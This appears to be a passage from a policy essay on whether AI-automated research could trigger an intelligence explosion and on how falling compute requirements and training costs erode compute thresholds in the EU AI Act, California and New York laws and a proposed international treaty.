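Efficiency alone isn't enough because people still have to do the remaining tasks. Under Tadepalli's central assumptions, research would go at most about six times as fast if AI did half of all tasks using no compute and every human moved to the other half. Capability alone isn't enough either, because a fixed number of chips has to cover more and more tasks.

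Tadepalli measures efficiency mainly by how much the compute needed to run a model of a given ability has fallen, since that determines how many AI researchers the chips can run. Combining this with estimates from training gives a gain of 2.5-fold a year. Staff grew 2.4-fold, so the returns on efficiency are 1.07. The measure of capability is METR's time horizon, which has doubled every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli estimates that each doubling lets AI do about 60 percent of the work that previously only people could do, and attributes 46 percent of the horizon's growth to software. The returns on capability are 3.45.

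Both figures are very uncertain, with 95 percent intervals of 0.45 to 2.52 for efficiency and 0.60 to 8.22 for capability. When Tadepalli drew the inputs at random from their plausible ranges, 49 percent of the draws produced an explosion. The rate at which efficiency improves accounted for 45 percent of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, more than any other input. None of the draws in the slowest fifth for efficiency improvement produced an explosion, compared with 85 percent of those in the fastest fifth.

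Tadepalli notes that the 49 percent isn't a forecast, and it is probably too high for a world in which compute has stopped growing. The model includes only the compute used to run AI researchers, not the compute for their experiments or for training new models. The strongest objections to an explosion are based on those two omitted uses.

### AI systems that already improve training recipes

In *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (Ning, Li and colleagues, 2026), AI agents proposed changes to training programs, wrote the code, ran the experiments and used the results to choose what to try next. People set up the system but didn't intervene in any of the 1,197 trials. On a version of nanochat, the agents raised the average test score from 0.162 to 0.224 in 200 trials. In a language-model competition that people had already worked on heavily,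 they lowered the loss by only 0.8 percent in 900 trials.

The nanochat gain is impressive, but part of it doesn't count as a saving in FLOP. The agents had a fixed amount of time on the chips. One agent found that a slow way of computing attention was wasting some of that time, and later agents used the time saved to train on more text. Ning and colleagues also say that the agents combined known techniques and proposed nothing as new as the transformer.

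Choosing which experiment to run is harder than running it. Lin, Wang and colleagues (*Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models*, 2026) trained a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model to propose better model designs and training settings. On tasks it hadn't seen, its proposals for ordinary language models lowered the loss by an average of 0.017 bits per byte, compared with 0.007 for OpenAI's GPT-6-sol. Before this training, the Qwen model's proposals raised the loss on average, and 39 percent of them still raised it afterwards.

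The study also shows why compute for experiments matters. Lin and colleagues calculated that testing every proposal during training would take 25,600 runs and more than $16 million, although each run would use only about 2.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, less than a ten-thousandth of GPT-3's compute. They made the research much cheaper by having another language model predict most of the results. But when that model worked from a fixed set of past experiments, its rankings eventually became worse than random, so they had to keep running some of the proposals and giving it the new results.

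Some evidence also comes from the largest runs. METR spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic now improves its models about twice as fast as before on well-defined tasks, and that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4 when it includes other companies' models. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of the reasoning.

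Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much faster researchers must be working for the overall rate of progress to double. Better methods are only one source of progress, so they would have to improve two to three times as fast. If labour and compute for experiments matter equally, labour must speed up by the square of that, or 4 to 9 times. After allowing for ideas getting harder to find, Cotra estimates about 10 times, close to the 12 times that Anthropic's staff report. With the smaller share that Ho and Whitfill give to labour, the speed-up is the cube instead of the square, or 8 to 27 times.

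METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration. But Anthropic's compute is still growing, so the finding can't show what would happen if it stopped. If Cotra is right that a tenfold speed-up in labour only doubles the pace of progress, other inputs already limit progress a good deal.

### What researchers expect

Ho leans against an explosion because he expects compute to be a strong bottleneck. He still thinks automated research would speed up progress, and puts about a 15 percent chance on something as extreme as a 100,000-fold efficiency gain in one year. Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* makes a much higher central guess of a millionfold gain in effective compute in the first year after full automation. That equals more than three successive 67-fold gains, or about five years of progress at the earlier pace.

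The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel changed his position in November. He expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030 (Patel, 2026, *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*). His main reason is how quickly AI progressed to solving major problems in mathematics. Persistent trial and error should be even more useful to AI companies than to mathematicians, because mathematicians want to understand why a result is true, while AI companies mostly care whether a training method works. The comparison is weakest on testing, because a computer can check a proof with little compute, while testing a method for the largest models may take a training run of nearly that size.

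Later that month, two researchers debated this in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026). Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind put the chance of a software-driven explosion in the next three years at 10 to 20 percent, while Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, put it above 50 percent. Erdil thinks they disagree mainly about whether better AI could use a fixed amount of compute and data so much more efficiently that the feedback continues through many factors of ten. He thinks there is too little evidence to be confident that it could. Kokotajlo thinks AI companies will probably automate their research fully in 2027, and that weaknesses such as the need for huge amounts of data would then disappear fairly quickly.

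They agreed that the difference between their probabilities isn't huge, and that even Erdil's figure is high enough to need a plan.

### Experiments that could settle more of it

Ho and Whitfill think further statistics on existing models will add little, and propose experiments instead, such as varying training data and algorithms separately to see which produced the gains. They think an explosion is less likely if much of the gain came from data. Patel and Han have since run a small version of this experiment and found that data contributed more than algorithms, but it is debatable whether this makes an explosion less likely. Epoch AI's essay suggests that AI systems might drive an explosion just by building better practice problems for reinforcement learning.

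Another proposal is to give researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and compare what they discover. If teams with a tenth of the compute found nearly as many useful methods, a fixed supply of chips would slow progress less than the two-thirds share suggests. This experiment would be much easier to run with the agents in Ning and colleagues' study than with people, since a researcher could start identical teams of agents with different budgets.

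Ho and Whitfill also want to test methods from small runs in progressively larger ones. This is affordable at GPT-3's scale. The hardware and energy for one run cost about $600,000 by the earlier estimate, although a fair comparison also needs runs with the older method, which take more compute to reach the same result. Only a few companies could run these tests at the scale of the largest models, and they have commercial reasons to keep the results secret.

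## Setting compute limits when requirements fall

At late-2026 prices, a run of GPT-3's size costs only about $600,000 in rented chip time. This is a problem for rules that use training compute to decide which models need oversight. Such rules can still identify the largest runs, but they can't keep a particular ability scarce for long unless the authorities keep lowering the limit or algorithmic progress slows.

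### What a GPT-3-sized run costs

OpenAI used about 210,000 H100-hours to train gpt-oss-20b, and the price of an hour depends on how a customer buys it. In mid-October, completed rentals averaged $2.74 an hour and the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) gives $2.95 for late November. The cloud company Nebius raised its on-demand price to $4.50 in October, according to TMTPost's *GPU租赁最高涨21%，云计算服务提供商Nebius盘前涨超9%*.

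| Price | Per H100-hour | 210,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Completed rentals, mid-October 2026 | $2.74 | $575,000 |
| Implied rental price, 28 November 2026 | $2.95 | $620,000 |
| Median advertised price, mid-October 2026 | $3.53 | $741,000 |
| Nebius, on demand, from 1 October 2026 | $4.50 | $945,000 |

Prices can also rise. *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (정, 2026) reported that the H100 rate went from $2.69 to $3.28 in the month to 7 September, apparently because companies that couldn't get newer chips rented old ones. A newer chip, the B200, currently rents for $9.52 an hour, 3.2 times the price of an H100, but performs only about 2.3 times as many operations per second at 16-bit precision, so the same run would cost about 40 percent more on B200s.

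Cottier and colleagues estimate that GPT-4's final training run cost about $40 million. The leaked figures imply 57 million A100-hours, or $57 million at a dollar an hour. A GPT-3-sized run at late-November prices is therefore 65 to 90 times cheaper.

Experiments and failed attempts would bring the total compute cost to between $740,000 and $2.5 million, using the range that Cottier and colleagues found for large developers. Staff could easily cost as much again, since five engineers paid $200,000 each add $1 million a year. Text is cheaper, because anyone can download trillions of tokens that other developers have already filtered.

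### Who can train such a model

A well-funded university laboratory, a start-up, almost any government and some criminal groups could afford to spend a few million dollars. The Allen Institute for AI has already trained a 7-billion-parameter model with four-fifths of GPT-3's compute and published its data and methods, so a newcomer can reuse them. A training run of 210,000 chip-hours takes 34 days on 256 rented H100s, or a year and a half on 16, which cost about $500,000 to buy in 2025.

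Most small developers have no reason to pay to train a model from scratch, because they can download gpt-oss-20b for free. They can also fine-tune it, which costs about $6,000 if it takes 1 percent of the original compute. Abilities therefore spread to small groups mainly through published models. The cost of training from scratch matters most when the companies that have an ability keep their models private, because it determines how long they can keep the ability to themselves.

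### Thresholds in law and in a proposed agreement

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The European Commission's guidelines use a lower threshold, 10²³ FLOP, as a sign that a model is general-purpose, if it can generate language, or images or video from text. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, use a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP. California's law counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards the total, and applies its strictest requirements only to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue.

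*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty with far stricter limits. The United States and China would lead a halt, possibly for decades, on progress towards AI that is far better than people at all mental work. No government has adopted the plan, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will doesn't exist.

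| Rule | Threshold (FLOP) | Above the threshold | A run of 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft treaty, monitoring | 10²² | Developers need approval and may use only listed methods | 32 times over |
| EU guidelines, general-purpose model | 10²³ | Developers document the model and summarise its training data | 3 times over |
| Draft treaty, further training of existing models | 10²³ | Prohibited | Doesn't apply to a new model |
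| Draft treaty, new training | 10²⁴ | Prohibited | 3 times under |
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | 10²⁵ | Developers notify the Commission, assess risks and report serious incidents | 32 times under |
| California and New York | 10²⁶ | Large developers publish safety frameworks and report incidents | 317 times under |

GPT-4's estimated training compute is twice the EU's threshold for systemic risk. A model that matched GPT-4 on GPT-3's compute would fall far below that threshold, although the Commission can also designate a model as posing systemic risk on other grounds.

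The treaty's cap of 10²⁴ FLOP is slightly below what DeepSeek used for V3. Scher and colleagues chose it because they don't expect models of that size to be dangerous with 2025 methods and wanted room for some further progress. They set a separate cap on post-training because developers had already trained 50 to 100 models above 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025. Many of those models are free to download, so nobody can recall them, but making large changes to them takes enough chips to be detectable.

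### How long a threshold holds

Suppose that an ability takes 10²⁵ FLOP today. At the rates discussed earlier, the compute needed for it would fall as follows.

| Fall in compute per year | Time until a tenth is enough | Needed after two years (FLOP) | Needed after five years (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 25 months | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | 4.1 × 10²² |
| 10-fold | 12 months | 1.0 × 10²³ | 1.0 × 10²⁰ |
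| 20-fold | 9 months | 2.5 × 10²² | 3.1 × 10¹⁸ |

The last column gives good reason to doubt that the fastest rates can continue. If the compute requirement fell 20-fold a year, after five years it would be about 1/300 of the compute OpenAI used for GPT-2.

But over shorter periods, some falls have been that fast. EU lawmakers agreed on a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP in December 2023, when GPT-4 was still the leading model. Twenty months later, OpenAI released gpt-oss-20b, which beats GPT-4 at science and programming with about a thirtieth of that compute. Qwen 3.5 Flash came out a year after GPT-4.5 and scores higher on the ECI. If Alibaba trained it on 36 trillion tokens, its pre-training would fit under the treaty's cap of 10²⁴ FLOP, while GPT-4.5 used 380 times the cap. The comparison favors the small model because it reasons at length and may have learned from larger ones, but a regulator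 who wanted the cap to keep GPT-4.5's abilities out of reach would have had very little time.

### The argument that compute rules will fail

*The Closing Window*, published in August 2026, argues that governments could lose the option of restraining AI before they decide whether to use it. A limit on training compute works only if dangerous models need large clusters that inspectors can watch, and if models below the limit stay harmless. Falling compute requirements weaken both conditions. Governments must keep lowering the limit, and eventually a dangerous model needs so few chips that nobody can find them.

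The draft treaty shows how soon that could happen. It leaves clusters of up to 16 H100s unmonitored. At 40 percent of peak speed, such a cluster performs

16 × (9.89 × 10¹⁴) × 0.40 × 90 days × 86,400 seconds ≈ 4.9 × 10²² FLOP

in 90 days, a twentieth of the treaty's cap. That run would be illegal without approval, but inspectors wouldn't be watching the chips. If the compute needed fell 3-fold a year, a hidden cluster could reproduce the best model allowed today in 2.7 years. At 10-fold a year it would take 1.3 years. Methods for training one model across many separate sites would shorten the wait further, because a group could combine several clusters that are each small enough to escape monitoring.

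*The Closing Window* treats algorithmic progress as almost impossible to reverse, because nobody can make people forget a published method. A dangerous model is nearly as hard to eliminate. Training one may take 10,000 chips or more, but a few chips can run it, and the largest downloadable models take up about one terabyte. Even a developer that deleted every copy could not reliably prove it to a rival government.

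The argument's weakness is that nobody knows which abilities would be catastrophic or how much compute they require. GPT-4's abilities clearly weren't catastrophic. *The Closing Window* accepts that there is no measurable point of no return and concludes that governments should act early. Its immediate proposals are much less burdensome than a halt and include tracking where AI chips are, selling small customers cloud access instead of chips, and keeping chip manufacturing concentrated.

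### Warning from the largest runs

One reply is that a threshold can be useful even if it doesn't keep an ability scarce forever. If new dangers appear first in the largest training runs, a rule that covers those runs gives governments warning. The compute needed for an ability would fall from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ FLOP in about two years if algorithmic efficiency improved 3-fold a year, or in about nine months if it improved 20-fold a year. Software companies could use that time to fix security holes, and health agencies could improve their screening for dangerous pathogens.

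Training compute is an imperfect guide to how dangerous a model is. OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, but GPT-5 is the better model because of its post-training. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) describe the size of pre-training as only "sometimes" a proxy for risk, and expect that agreements may later have to cover post-training and running models.

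A delay also helps only if defenders can use it. Scher and colleagues doubt they always can, because some attacks, possibly including biological ones, may stay much cheaper than any defence. The reply is therefore stronger for cyberattacks, where a model that finds a flaw can help repair it, than for weapons with no good countermeasure.

### Revising the limits

Governments can also change the thresholds. The European Commission can amend the AI Act's threshold without a new law, and California requires a state department to recommend updates to its definitions every year from 2027. Under the draft treaty, the head of the technical body could lower a limit immediately if waiting posed a security risk. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the treaty's governing council, initially the United States and China, approved it.

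Whether a compute threshold should rise or fall depends on its purpose. A threshold aimed at the few largest developers has to rise as their training runs grow, or it will start to cover ordinary companies, but one meant to keep an ability out of reach has to fall as that ability takes less compute to train. A new model that matches an old one with too little compute to reach the threshold would defeat a ban, but it does limited harm to the laws in force, which mostly require disclosure and risk management.

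Lowering a limit gets harder as it approaches what ordinary people can afford. If requirements fell tenfold a year, a limit of 10²⁵ FLOP would have to fall to 10²² in three years. A run of that size takes about 7,000 H100-hours at 40 percent of peak speed and costs $21,000. The treaty's estimate of about a week on 16 H100s assumes close to full speed; at 40 percent, the run would take 18 days. Regulators would then have to check student projects, and models that developers had trained legally under the old limit would still exist.

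### Why a cap might last longer

The treaty's case for restricting research starts from a 3-fold fall in compute requirements each year. Forethought objects that part of this progress depended on growing training runs, so capping their size would also slow it. Its earlier comparison of growing and fixed compute implies that a tenfold fall would take at least 3.6 years under a cap, instead of 1.8.

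A cap would also stop developers from training better teachers. Scher's 20-fold rate in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* depends partly on such teachers. Under a worldwide cap, small developers could keep using existing large models as teachers, but the gains from doing so would gradually run out. The 20-fold rate is therefore a poor guide to how fast a well-enforced cap would erode, but a better one for the EU's threshold, because developers can still train above it.

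Forethought draws the opposite lesson for plans that let compute grow while holding back research. One such plan, *AI 2040*, would raise the largest runs from 10²⁶ to 10³² FLOP by 2035. With that much compute, methods that need large scale to work might become obvious, just as even a bad programmer could now show that the transformer is far better than the LSTM.

### How much compute new methods need

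Compute limits could also slow the discovery of new methods, depending on how much compute researchers need for experiments. For the 36 innovations in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 mentioned earlier, Barnett added up the compute used to train every model in each original paper and recorded the combined speed of the chips.

| Innovation | Year | Compute for the experiments (FLOP) | Hardware, in H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
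| Transformer | 2017 | 4.0 × 10¹⁹ | less than 1 |
| ZeRO (splits parameters, gradients and optimizer data across chips) | 2019 | negligible | 51 |
| FlashAttention | 2022 | 6.2 × 10²⁰ | 3 |
| Chinchilla scaling laws | 2022 | 1.1 × 10²³ | not reported |
| DeepSeek's small experts | 2024 | 1.2 × 10²³ | not reported |
| Predicting several tokens at once | 2024 | 3.9 × 10²³ | not reported |

Nine of the 36 took almost no compute. Most of these are faster ways of doing the same calculation, so researchers could confirm that they worked without training a whole model, though the tests sometimes needed hundreds of chips.

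Barnett found that about half of the innovations would have been possible under a cap equal to GPT-2's training compute, and about half under a hardware limit of eight H100s. Doubling either limit would have changed little, because the projects vary in size by many orders of magnitude. Barnett concludes that caps on compute alone probably wouldn't slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and that American export controls on chips are unlikely to slow it much in rival countries.

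The catalogue is even less encouraging for the draft treaty, which limits single runs rather than whole projects. Of the 36 innovations, 35 each took less compute across all their experiments than one GPT-3-sized run, and all 36 totals were below 10²⁴ FLOP. For 24 innovations the total was below 10²² FLOP, so none of their runs would have needed approval.

The result looks different for the eight innovations from 2024. Only one took less than 10²² FLOP, and the other seven took at least 6.6 × 10²². Among projects that used a significant amount of compute, the amount grew 2.5-fold a year, much faster than chips became cheaper. If that continued, the typical project in 2028 would use 10²⁴ FLOP and about 1,000 H100s, and a cap at those levels could start to matter. The finding about eight H100s is also less certain than it seems, because the papers give hardware figures for only 23 innovations,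 including only one of the seven that used the most compute.

Researchers may have used that much compute simply because they had it. With less, they would run smaller tests and abandon bad ideas sooner, so the published totals can overstate the compute a discovery requires. The totals can also understate it, because they omit failed attempts, earlier work and later full-scale checks. Sanderson and colleagues expect hardware limits to slow progress without stopping it, but they think the limits could hold back methods that need scale, which have often brought the biggest gains.

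### Limiting research as well as training

If training limits leave most research untouched, a government that wants a cap to last for decades has to restrict research too. Scher and colleagues accept this reluctantly, calling such restrictions "normally a bad idea". Besides steady progress, they worry that a single discovery can be worth years of ordinary improvement, as the transformer was, and that a completely different approach to AI might need few chips.

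Scher and colleagues propose a treaty that would ban research to make general-purpose AI more capable but allow work on narrow uses such as self-driving cars. For any run above 10²² FLOP, inspectors would read the code and data and check every method against an approved list. The list would cover ways of generating training data, so inspectors could refuse a run that learned from a larger model. Below 10²² FLOP, enforcement would rely on interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence agencies. Scher and colleagues think this could work because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to the banned research.

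Restricting research would still be far more intrusive than counting chips, and whether it is justified depends on how long the limits have to last. If Forethought is right about scale, a low cap on training might be enough for a delay of a few years. *The Closing Window* expects some research restrictions to be necessary for any delay longer than a few months. Neither view helps with a disclosure law like California's, which doesn't depend on stopping research.

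AI systems that do research would make enforcement much harder. The experiments in Lin and colleagues' study took about 2.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP each, less than 1/400 of the treaty's monitoring threshold. Interviewing scientists wouldn't reveal a program that proposes and tests its own ideas. Inspectors would have to watch the chips that run AI models as well as those that train them. The treaty is meant to bring about a halt before that becomes necessary.
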